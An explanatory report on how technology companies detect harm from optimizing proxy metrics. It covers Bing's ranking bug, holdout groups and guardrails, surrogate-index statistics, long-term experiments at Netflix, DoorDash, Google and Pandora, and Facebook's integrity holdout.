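# Early warning signs of harmful optimization: what companies measured, noticed and missed

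## How a rising metric can hide harm, and what counts as an early warning

Companies that run search engines, social feeds, advertising auctions, lending models or chatbots usually improve them by picking a number and changing the system until the number goes up. Optimization is harmful when the number rises at the expense of the goal it stood for, or of something nobody was counting. The number is typically a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity, such as clicks, used in place of a goal that is hard to measure, such as whether people found what they wanted. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The damage often takes months or years to appear in a company's revenue or in the number of people who stay, so it is worth asking which signals moved earlier and whether anyone acted on them.

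### The Bing ranking bug

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's top executives had two main long-term goals, to increase the company's share of all search queries and its revenue per search. Many projects pursued these goals, and the bug appeared to advance both.

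When search results are bad, people who do not find an answer search again, so queries go up. The ads stay the same but look more useful by comparison, so people click on them more and revenue goes up too. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which makes more money at first but loses customers over time.

To find a better target they broke the query count into three factors:

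queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a user has ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 20. If worse results lead the user to make 2.4 queries per session, the total rises to 24. If the user later starts using a rival and has only eight sessions a month, the total falls to about 19, below where it began. A short test would end before this drop and record only the increase.

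In an A/B test, the number of users can't show which version is better, because the company decides how many people get each one. A low number of queries per session can mean that people found the answer quickly or that they gave up, so that metric is ambiguous. That leaves sessions per user, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. By 2012, sessions per user was a key part of the criterion Bing used to judge its experiments.

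The argument for a long-term loss is incomplete, because Kohavi and colleagues give no figure for sessions per user during the bug and did not leave the bad results running to see who left. They also acknowledge that they are assuming a better experience brings in more users per month, since no A/B test can measure that. But another case in the same paper makes a long-term loss more plausible. A different bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had still not fully returned to its earlier level.

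Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely, because running a test longer doesn't help as it does with most metrics. Over a month, the differences between users grew faster than the average, which cancelled the benefit of the extra users who arrived. A team that wants more precision has to put more users into the test each day. Clickthrough measurements do become more precise with time, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to prefer clickthrough even though it is the worse target.

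Google's managers argued over the same trade-off seven years later, in an e-mail thread that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case (Gomes, 2019, *Re*). The company was about to set a goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% that year. Shashi Thakur, who worked under the head of search, Ben Gomes, objected that helping people finish a task efficiently can reduce queries in the short term, and that use and queries grow only later. Thakur compared search to a mall whose owners want shoppers to return often, even if they look at fewer products on each visit. Nick Fox, another manager, saw no reason to avoid changes that raised queries if they were reasonable and looked good on other metrics.

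### Slow measures, and ways to get ahead of them

A lagging metric moves only after harm has built up. It may belong to the company (revenue, loan defaults, retention) or come from outside (people's losses, injuries, fines). *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines retention as a measure of the active choice to use a platform, through daily or monthly active users or sessions. A leading indicator moves before the lagging metric and helps predict it. The lead time is the interval between the first recorded signal and the movement of the lagging metric.

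Revenue per user can be a proxy when measured over two weeks and a lagging metric when measured over several years. A bug can raise it in the first period but would probably lower it in the second. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the very short term. Amazon kept them up for months, until staff could show that they were hurting both customers' long-term happiness and Amazon's revenue.

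One of the two standard defences against this is a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of users whom the company keeps off a set of changes for months or years to measure the changes' combined effect. Cunningham and colleagues say that a typical experiment before a launch lasts one or two weeks, while a typical team goal measured against a holdout covers six to twelve months. A harm that takes longer than two weeks to develop can therefore go undetected in every launch test and still show up in the holdout comparison, though by then most users already have the changes.

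The other defence is to watch more than one number. A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if it improves the main target. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* describes an Airbnb team that stopped showing the house rules at checkout to increase bookings. Bookings rose, but review ratings fell.

InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes when Airbnb's system flags such a conflict. The first check escalates a test if a protected metric falls by more than a set threshold. The second requires the measurement error to be small relative to that threshold (for example, below 0.8 of it), so that a test doesn't pass just because it had too few users to detect a loss. For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, a third check escalates any statistically significant fall, however small. The affected teams discuss each escalated test and may still launch the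 change.

Guardrails detect only the harm that a company chose to measure, and only while the test runs. Spotify repeatedly sees changes whose early benefit reverses within weeks, according to *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* (Rydberg, 2026). A company that checks its guardrails only once, at the end of a short test, will miss these reversals.

### Harm that comes back to the company, and harm that does not

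In the Bing and Amazon cases, the harm would eventually have hurt the company that caused it, because searchers can switch to a rival and shoppers can go elsewhere. Similarly, a lender that approves people who cannot repay will eventually have the bad loans on its own books. Even a company that cares only about its own money therefore has a reason to look for early warnings of this kind. Gomes argued in the Google thread that the company needed to keep its users "for the long run".

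Other harm falls on people whose losses may never enter the company's accounts. Someone who never sees a job advertisement because the system learned to show it to other people does not cancel a subscription. The victim of a fraudulent ad may keep using the site that carried it, and the site has already collected the fee. In such cases, the lagging metric has to come from outside the company. A fine or a lawsuit can make the company bear part of the loss, but usually years later and only if somebody brings the case.

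Harm is harder to detect when users keep coming back against their own better judgement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that engaging people does not show that recommendations serve their long-term interests, and it treats widespread regret or reports of lost self-control as a sign that a design has failed. Compulsively checking a feed raises sessions per user, the target that made sense for Bing, so it would look like an improvement. Retention would look healthy too. A flat or rising lagging metric inside the company is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and for some products it is hardly evidence at all.

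### Four dates and a verdict

Cases as different as a search engine and a loan book can be compared by recording the same four dates for each. The first signal is the earliest dated record of a number or observation that pointed to the harm, whether or not anyone read it at the time. The first escalation is the day someone took the matter to a person who could change the system. The decision is the day the company changed the system, withdrew it or chose to keep it. The fourth date is when the lagging metric moved. If the first signal comes two years before that date but nobody escalates for 20 months, the company has only four months to act before the metric moves.

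The verdict describes what became of the signal.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Caught and acted on | People with authority learned of the signal and changed or withdrew the system because of it, whether in good time or late |
| Seen and overruled | People with authority learned of the signal and kept the system essentially as it was |
| Recorded but unread | The company held the data, but nobody examined it or nobody took it to a decision-maker |
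| No signal existed | Nothing that the company or anyone else was measuring would have revealed the harm |

The Bing bug was caught and acted on. Kohavi and colleagues do not date it, and because it occurred inside an experiment, they report no later fall in share or revenue, so there is no lead time to measure. The problem with Amazon's pop-up ads was also caught and acted on, but only after the ads had run for months. Linden does not say when anyone began to doubt them.

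After a failure, almost any dip in an old chart can look like a warning. A signal should count only if it appeared before the lagging metric moved and there is some reason besides the timing to connect it with the harm. It is hardest to establish that no signal existed, because a company may have had one and never released it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders learn about such cases mainly from companies' own papers and blogs, leaks, court exhibits and regulators' reports. Companies tend to publish about cases that ended well. Even the Bing paper, which is about mistakes, describes ones that Microsoft's analysts had understood and presents them as lessons for others.

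Rydberg's article is a more obvious case of self-interest, since it appears on a Spotify site that sells experimentation software. Rydberg first presents the headline figure, 42%, as the share of experiments that Spotify rolls back after guardrail metrics detect regressions, but later includes changes that simply failed to improve their target metric. Such failures are common. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they targeted. The share of Spotify's experiments in which a guardrail caught actual damage could therefore be much lower than 42%.

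Leaks and lawsuits are biased the other way, toward warnings that managers ignored, because employees who copy documents and lawyers who select exhibits are looking for those. Regulators can demand a wider range of files, but they mostly open inquiries after complaints or losses. A count of caught and ignored harms across the public record would therefore partly reflect who released the documents. If most company papers describe harm that staff caught, and most court exhibits describe warnings that managers overruled, we still can't tell how often companies in general heed warnings.

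Some signals are never written down, or are later removed from written records. *Re* includes a message in which Thakur reports that a colleague had asked for the query-growth numbers to be removed from the company's written goals, fearing that leaks would create expectations among investors. Thakur still wanted an internal goal that included them. *Google Trains Its Employees To Shield Emails And Other Documents From Review*, which argues the case against the company and quotes selectively, cites an internal warning that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery". Employees who have read such a warning have a reason to raise doubts in conversation rather than in writing. An outsider may then date the first escalation too late, or conclude that nobody read a signal that several people had discussed.

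False alarms are the least documented cases, because nobody leaks memos about harms that didn't happen and few companies write papers about them. But the value of a signal depends on how often it gives false alarms. Suppose that complaints rose before nine of ten documented failures, but also before 300 launches that did no harm. A rise in complaints would then have correctly predicted harm only about 3% of the time.

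Airbnb's guardrails provide a rare public count of alarms, including those that did not stop a launch. According to InfoQ, the system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers stopped about five. Some of the other 20 may have been flagged because of statistical noise, while in others the reviewers may have accepted a real loss on one metric for a gain on another, so the 20 can't be assumed to be false alarms. Telling these cases apart would have required following the launches for a year or more to see what happened to guests and hosts, and InfoQ reports no such follow-up.

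## When a short-term measure can stand in for a long-term one

To know within two weeks what a change will do over six months, a company needs an early measurement that can stand in for the later one. Medical researchers faced this problem long before web companies did. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often use tumour size as an early stand-in, or surrogate, for survival. A good surrogate gives people most of the waiting period to act. But somebody has to wait for the long-term outcome at least once to check that a surrogate is good, and companies usually adopt surrogates to avoid waiting.

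### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate index

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that a valid surrogate must meet. Among people with the same surrogate value, outcomes must be distributed the same way whether or not they were treated. The usual causal reading is that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. If clicks were a valid surrogate for staying with a streaming service, people who clicked 20 times under a new ranking system would be as likely to stay as people who clicked 20 times under the old one.

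A single short-term measure rarely captures every way a change affects people, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such measures, or surrogates, into one prediction of the long-term outcome, called a surrogate index. The method needs an experiment that records who received the treatment and their surrogates, but whose long-term outcome is not yet known. It also needs older records that contain the surrogates and the outcome, but nothing about the treatment. The researcher uses the older records to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the surrogates, applies it to everyone in the experiment, and compares the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

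One of their examples is a policy of smaller school classes, with high school graduation as the outcome and two test scores as surrogates. If the model is linear, the forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast effect = b₁ × effect on maths score + b₂ × effect on reading score

The experiment supplies the two effects, and the older records supply the weights b₁ and b₂.

The forecast is correct under three assumptions. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogates, Y the outcome, X what the researcher knew about each person beforehand, and P the sample a person belongs to (E for the experiment, O for the older records). The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

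- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Here Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, and likewise for S. Among similar people in the experiment, who got the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have fared.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. This is Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X. People with the same surrogates and the same background have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment as in the older records.

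Random assignment ensures that the first assumption holds. The other two are a matter of judgement, because one dataset lacks the outcome and the other lacks the treatment. Athey and colleagues prove that no such data could contradict the three assumptions taken together.

Clickbait illustrates the danger. Suppose the older records come from informative advertisements, where people who click often go on to buy. A company then tests a clickbait advertisement that draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. An index based only on clicks would predict extra sales that don't happen. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error, since people who click out of curiosity tend to leave quickly.

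The method did well in a trial where the long-term result was already known. Athey and colleagues used nine years of records from GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes in Riverside and the treatment assignments at three other sites, then forecast the Riverside result from the first six quarters of data. The directly measured effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the average quarterly employment rate over 36 quarters. The forecast came close to that, with a standard error 35% smaller, and would have been available to officials seven and a half years earlier. Athey and colleagues still do not ask anyone to trust a new index on the evidence of this trial, and propose a library of indices that have been checked against long-term results in several studies.

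### The surrogate paradox

A treatment's effect on a surrogate can even be in the opposite direction from its effect on the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, disturbances of the heartbeat that often precede cardiac death. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced arrhythmias, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.

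Simple arithmetic is enough to produce it. Suppose that

long-term effect = b × effect on clicks + direct effect

and that each extra click has in the past gone with 0.2 more visits in a later month, so b = 0.2. A change adds 5 clicks per user. It also annoys people in a way that clicks do not register, and this costs 1.5 later visits. The forecast from clicks is 0.2 × 5 = +1.0 visits, while the truth is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. Had the direct effect been −0.9, the truth would have been +0.1, and the company would have been right to launch on the strength of a forecast ten times too high.

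Athey and colleagues derive the error for the general case. Leaving out background characteristics, let ρ be the treated share of the experiment and ρ(S) the treated share among people with surrogate values S. Then

true effect − forecast = average of [direct effect at S × ρ(S)(1 − ρ(S)) / ρ(1 − ρ)]

When the treatment barely shifts the surrogates, as in most online tests, the fraction is close to 1, so nearly all of the direct effect becomes error. A researcher who assumes a maximum size for the direct effect can bound the true long-term effect. Without that assumption, and with an outcome that has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any value for that effect.

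A direct effect is only one way a surrogate can mislead. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk: whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether something else might cause both the surrogate and the outcome, and whether the treatment might move the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. To illustrate the third, a feed that gets extra clicks only from people who would have stayed anyway does not improve retention, however strongly clicks and retention are correlated among everyone else.

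Hidden common causes of the surrogate and the outcome break Prentice's criterion even when the treatment works only through the surrogate. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives an example with S = W + U and Y = S + U, where W is the treatment and U is an unmeasured trait. If S is clicks, Y is later visits and U is free time, then in older records, where nobody was treated, clicks equal U and visits equal 2U, so a model fitted to them predicts two visits per click. When the treatment adds one click, the model forecasts two more visits, but the true gain is one because the treatment doesn't give anyone more free time. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for this kind of confounding.

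Even a large violation can go undetected. Chen took the Hillstrom dataset, a retailer's email experiment with 64,000 customers, hid most of the purchases and forecast them. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check designed to detect the problem did so in only 11% of random splits of the data. The same check did detect a violation in an advertising experiment by the company Criteo, which had 14 million users. But more data does not solve the problem. In Chen's simulations, larger samples made smaller violations detectable, but they also narrowed the confidence intervals, so smaller violations were enough to make the intervals miss the true effect too often.

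Chen recommends PPI++. Like a surrogate index, it predicts everyone's long-term outcome, but it corrects the predictions using people who joined early enough for their real outcomes to be known. It is less precise than a surrogate index when the index is valid, but safer when it isn't. A company can't use PPI++ if it must decide before any real outcomes are known.

### Fourteen days against sixty-three at Netflix

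The largest public test of a surrogate index on real product decisions comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 test arms (versions compared with the existing one) from 200 tests of personalization algorithms. They tested whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days. Their index was an auto-surrogate, meaning that it used only early readings of the long-term metric itself. A linear model predicted the metric's 63-day average from its first 14 daily values. They trained the model either on the same users' behaviour before the test or on another test in the same product area, with similar results.

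The two readings led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time. The index was less reliable for choosing which arms to launch. If Netflix had launched every arm with a significant gain on the index, 79% of those arms would also have shown a significant gain on day 63 (the index's precision). Netflix would have launched 65% of all the arms with a significant gain on day 63 (the index's recall).

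These figures are compatible because most arms show no clear effect, and the short-term and long-term measures easily agree on those. Suppose the 63-day data justify launching 100 of 1,000 arms.

| | Launch on day 63 | No launch on day 63 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index recommends launch | 65 | 17 | 82 |
| Index recommends no launch | 35 | 883 | 918 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

These invented counts reproduce the reported precision (65 of 82) and recall (65 of 100). The index agrees with the 63-day data in 948 cases, or about 95%, while a rule of never launching anything would agree in 900. The real counts must differ somewhat, and the published figures do not quite fit together. Zhang and colleagues report no significant effect for about 86.5% of arms on the index and 79% on the 63-day data, so the two could agree on at most 92.5% of arms.

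They argue that running shorter tests more than makes up for the missed launches. With a recall of 65%, a company needs about 53% more tests to find the same gains, but cutting tests from two months to two weeks could in principle make room for 300% more. Across the 1,098 arms, the index would never have recommended a version that was significantly worse on day 63, which is the result most relevant to harm.

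The agreement between the 14-day reading and the 63-day average is good evidence about harms that appear within nine weeks, in one metric, from changes to recommendations. Part of that agreement arises because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average. The two readings would also agree if a harm began in the third month, because neither would include it.

### What people from 15 platforms concluded

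*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports practitioners' views on the problem as a whole, drawn from a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Its authors include people from Pinterest, Netflix, Meta, Google, Uber and Booking.com. Their standard problem was to predict from seven days of clicks, comments and return visits how a change in ranking would affect daily active users after six months.

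Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an earlier statement from Microsoft that its analysts could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Participants named three exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. Bing's ranking bug is an example of the first. Participants also suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. But Sigerson and colleagues concede that there is little systematic public evidence, because few companies run long experiments.

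Workshop participants also agreed that an auto-surrogate is often hard to improve on. Managers can understand it, but they stop trusting an index with dozens of inputs when nobody can explain why it moved. Participants mostly judged success by whether the short test led to the same decision as a long one, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. The public evidence the workshop paper cites on this point is the Netflix study, which shares two authors with it, so the two sources should not count as independent.

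Auto-surrogates do poorly in several situations. Some metrics have no short version, such as monthly active users, which nobody can observe in a week-long test. Others depend on rare events such as travel bookings, so earlier signs of intent are more informative. A new product or a radical redesign may have little in common with the past. Where a platform can trade engagement for money in the short term, early revenue is a poor guide to later revenue. An auto-surrogate for revenue would have made the Bing bug look like a great success. Some effects also keep growing long after a normal test would end, as Google found when it varied the number of ads in search results.

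Several of the workshop's other points matter more for harm than for ordinary launches. Teams stop obviously bad tests early, so a company has many long experiments on changes that looked good and few on changes that looked bad. The company can check whether its surrogate predicts benefits, but must largely assume that the surrogate predicts harm equally well. Short tests also overrepresent the most active users and may miss people who rarely visit. If occasional users are the first to leave, a seven-day test could include almost none of them.

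A version of Goodhart's law applies here too. One participant raised the problem of "metric gaming". Suppose engagement on day 7 correlated with engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and the correlation would no longer hold. A surrogate that passed every check last year can therefore fail this year because people began optimizing for it. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company cannot validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

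### Learning from past experiments

A company with many finished experiments can compare rules for deciding launches by how much long-term gain each would have produced. This is more practical than asking whether Prentice's criterion holds. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, made this comparison using 123 past tests at Netflix. Simply adding up the measured gains of the versions each rule picks overstates the true gains, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. If ten useless versions compete, one will look best because it happened to get the keenest users, and its apparent gain is luck.

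The same luck makes bad proxies look good. Keen users click more and stay longer whatever version they see, so a test group that happens to get slightly more of them will show higher clicks and retention. A proxy can then seem to predict the long-term metric across hundreds of tests in which it caused no change in that metric. Chou and colleagues avoid this by splitting the users in each test into parts. They choose the winning version using all parts but one, measure its gain on the part they left out, and repeat this for each part.

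By this method, a new rule would have increased the total gain in Netflix's main metric by an estimated 33%. Under the rule, Netflix would look for a statistically significant gain in either the old proxy or an improved one, then launch the version that scored highest on the improved proxy. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the gain could be partly due to chance, but the change took little effort and Netflix adopted it.

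Sometimes the main metric is already available when the test ends, and the trouble is that it is too noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average for this case:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on main metric

The best weighting of the proxy and the main metric depends on the size of the test. The proxy should get most of the weight in a small test, where the main metric is mostly noise, but in a very large test the main metric is precise enough to use alone. Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main metric. About 60% of the arms had a significant effect on clicks and only about 25% on plays. At the median size of around 5 million users per arm, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. At 25 million users per arm, it put about 90% on plays.

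In the paper's simulations, companies that rely on a proxy alone launch more useless changes as their tests get larger, unless the proxy matches the main metric perfectly. A larger test can detect smaller real gains in clicks, including gains that do nothing for plays, so the large samples that usually protect against error instead make people more confident in the wrong metric.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested the surrogacy and comparability assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If both assumptions held and the relationships were linear, differences between the treated and untreated groups should develop over time in the same way as the underlying metric, but they did not (p = 0.000023). The link between early and late effects also varied across experiments. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 comparisons, it differed significantly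 between the 50 most similar experiments and the rest.

Their alternative uses past experiments, rather than individual users, as its examples. It finds experiments whose effects over the first 20 days resembled those of the new one, and uses them to predict the new experiment's effect on day 55. Only some past experiments now need to be comparable, but a change unlike anything the company has tried before would have no close matches. Hartog and colleagues had only averages for each experiment, so they could not compare their method with a surrogate index built from individual users' data.

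### Surrogates that fail for some users

A surrogate may work on average and mislead for part of the audience. Longer watch time might be a good sign in new users and a sign of fatigue in heavy ones. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, offers a score that takes this into account:

R = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR)

C is the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DA is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. FR, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect.

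Amudala tried it on 50 simulated tests made from Criteo's advertising data and 30 made from KuaiRec, a dataset from a short-video service. The best proxy's fragility rate was 13% for the advertising data and 68% for the video data. On average, decisions based on that proxy agreed 98.4% of the time with decisions made with knowledge of the long-term outcome.

The 98.4% score is almost worthless as evidence because launching everything would have scored the same. The oracle launched all 50 advertising tests and 29 of the 30 video tests, and the best proxy launched all 80. The 50 advertising tests were also random slices of a single trial, so they repeated one change instead of testing 50 different ones.

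The fragility figures are more interesting but hard to interpret. If the 7,176 KuaiRec users were divided evenly among 30 tests and five segments, each segment would contain about 48 people, so many of the reversals could be chance. Amudala also compares the proxy in each segment with the long-term effect on everyone, not on that segment. If a change harms heavy users but helps users overall, and the proxy correctly falls among heavy users, this counts as a failure of the proxy even though it is a warning the company would want. A better check would follow each segment's own long-term outcome, but that takes larger samples and a longer wait.

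### What a validated surrogate leaves out

All these methods start with someone choosing the outcome. For GAIN it was employment and earnings, and in the Netflix studies it was whatever metric the company wanted to raise. Validation can show that a surrogate predicts the chosen outcome, but it gives no information about anything else that happens to people.

Suppose a marketplace has a surrogate that perfectly predicts its revenue over the next year. It tests a change that lets in more fraudulent sellers, who pay the same fees as honest ones. Buyers lose money, but few of them stop using the site within the year. The surrogate rises, revenue later rises by the forecast amount, and the surrogate passes every validation study. More experiments or users would make the revenue forecast more precise but would still not reveal the buyers' losses.

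A short-term measure chosen because it predicts retention can miss harm to people who use a product compulsively, since they may stay despite the harm. Survey answers do not automatically fix this, because a company that selects questions by how well they predict retention will tend to discard questions about harm that does not make people leave.

Harm of this kind may be classed as "no signal existed" even if the company has excellent forecasts. To get an early warning of buyers' losses, the marketplace would first have to record those losses for some buyers over a long enough period, and then find out which early measurements correlate with them.

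## Long experiments and holdout groups in ads and feeds

Checking a surrogate takes long experiments, and the fullest public account of one comes from Google's search advertising team. The team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, call this "ads blindness" and the opposite, when good ads make people more inclined to click, "ads sightedness". Either habit takes weeks or months to form, so a two-week test of a page with more ads records nearly all of the extra revenue but only a little of the change in habits.

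### How Google isolated a learned habit

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that they couldn't measure the learned effect by running a test for several months and watching the gap between the two versions. The learned effect is small compared with the direct effect of showing more ads, and the direct effect drifts with the season and with other changes to the system. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this drift with a statistical model, so they changed the design of the experiment.

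Their first design adds a post-period. Suppose one group sees the usual number of ads for three months while another sees more. Google then shows both groups the usual number. Because everyone now sees the same kind of page, if the second group clicks on fewer ads than the first, the cause must be what its members saw earlier. Google runs a similar comparison before the test to check that the groups were alike to begin with. This design gives no results until the three months are over.

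The cookie-day design gives results while the test is running. Google recognises a participant by a cookie, a small file in the browser. In the main experiment the same cookies get version B every day. In a second experiment Google draws a new random set of cookies each day, from a large pool that normally gets version A, and gives them version B for that day only. On any given day both groups see version B, but one has seen it for weeks and the other hardly ever. The comparison is then:

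learned effect on day t = (clicks per ad, long-exposed users) ÷ (clicks per ad, freshly assigned users) − 1

A holiday or a system update on day t affects both groups, so it largely cancels out.

The price is a large pool of users and a more complicated experimentation system. According to Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, companies mostly reserve such designs for a few experiments in which a team already suspects that users will change their habits. Their own method, developed at Microsoft, needs only an ordinary A/B test:

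learned effect = (B − A in a later period) − (B − A in the first period)

It is more precise for the same number of users. But if the direct effect of version B is larger in December than in November, the formula counts the difference as learning, an error that Google's design avoids.

Microsoft saw this kind of signal early in a test on its msn.com home page, where it replaced a button that led to Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. But the gain on the button shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people were clicking out of habit, finding the wrong thing, and trying the neighbouring button to see whether it was broken too. People who looked at the daily figures as well as the total caught the harm before any lagging metric could move, and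 Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying more users. The daily figures for total clicks were much noisier, though, so a team watching only those could easily have missed the decline.

### The learning curve, and a loss that looks like a gain

Google used the cookie-day comparison to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. In each case, Hohnhold and colleagues found, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first, then more slowly towards a new level. An exponential curve fitted this reasonably well:

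L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

Here L(t) is the learned change in clicking after t days, L∞ is the level where it settles, and k is the speed of learning. One value of k worked for all ten changes.

An invented example shows how this can affect a launch decision. Suppose that extra ads raise revenue by 4% at first, but people eventually click 6% less on each ad. Revenue ends up at 1.04 × 0.94 = 0.978 of its starting level, a loss of about 2.2%. Suppose also that half of the decline in clicking happens in the first 30 days, roughly the pace that participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop reported for the effect of ranking changes on daily users of social media. After two weeks, clicking has fallen by only 1.7% and revenue is still up 2.3%. Revenue drops below its starting level on about day 44. A company that tests for two weeks would launch the change. If it also ran a cookie-day comparison,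 it could see clicking decline during those two weeks and estimate how far it would eventually fall.

Google then tried to predict L∞ from short-term measurements. Hohnhold and O'Brien found that it depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, as measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. The model works like a surrogate index, but Google fitted it to experiments. Google had few of these experiments, and each usually took about three months. Several also tested similar changes, which can make a model look more accurate than it is when tested on held-back data. The team kept the models simple because of these limits. Even so, the models predicted the effects of changes to page design much less well than the effects of changes to the choice of ads.

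The long-exposed group contains only people whose cookies survived for months, and such people may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that larger changes in treatment produced larger learned effects, that checks on groups where no effect should exist found none, and that there is no obvious reason why ad quality should predict a fault in cookies. The last point is the most persuasive, because a measurement error would have to track ad quality across many different studies to explain the results.

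Google acted on the results twice. In 2011 it changed the formula that selects and orders ads to give more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Experiments on smartphones in 2013 showed strong learned effects, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. The authors, who worked for the advertising business whose decisions they were describing, report that this was good for both users and the business. The case counts as caught and acted on, but the authors publish no revenue figures and don't say how long phones had carried too many ads before anyone measured it.

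Google's experiments measured harm to users only through lost clicks. Someone who lost money to a bad advertiser would appear in the data only if they clicked less afterwards.

The internet radio company Pandora found an even slower response when it varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), which describes the experiment, lists short duration, small samples and too narrow a range of tested values among the main weaknesses of business experiments. Some Pandora users listened less and others paid for an ad-free subscription, so not every lost hour of ad-supported listening was a loss to the company. Estimates of the long-term effect based on ordinary usage records instead of the experiment were often wrong, and sometimes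 had the wrong sign.

### Quality rules and tabloid videos

Ads are a simple case because everyone expects people to dislike too many of them. In a feed, the content people click on today may be what does damage later. The workshop paper by Cunningham and colleagues gathers much of the public evidence about this. The organisers drafted 20 propositions about ranking, and 18 people spent eight hours revising them. The participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. The authors then added public evidence for each proposition where they could find any. Some of the paper's statements rest on published or leaked results, but others rest on what unnamed platforms reported at the workshop, which outsiders can't check.

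The leaked results include a Facebook experiment that staff called the "minimal integrity holdout". Facebook removed some of the quality rules from its ranking formula for a random group of users. These rules lower the score of posts that, for example, look like clickbait or link to sites built mainly to show ads. Removing the rules for those two kinds of posts made the most difference. After one month the group was more active than other users by most measures, with impressions (items shown to users) up by around 0.4%, but after two years it was less active.

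Anyone judging the rules on the first month would have concluded that they reduced activity on Facebook and might have argued for dropping them. It is unclear when the evidence changed, because the one-month figure comes from a 2019 internal document, the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and Cunningham and colleagues give neither the size of the later fall nor the month in which the effect changed sign. They also don't connect the result with any decision, so we can't reach a verdict on the case. This holdout is more uncomfortable than most because it left people with less protection than everyone else for up to two years so that the company could measure the protection's effect.

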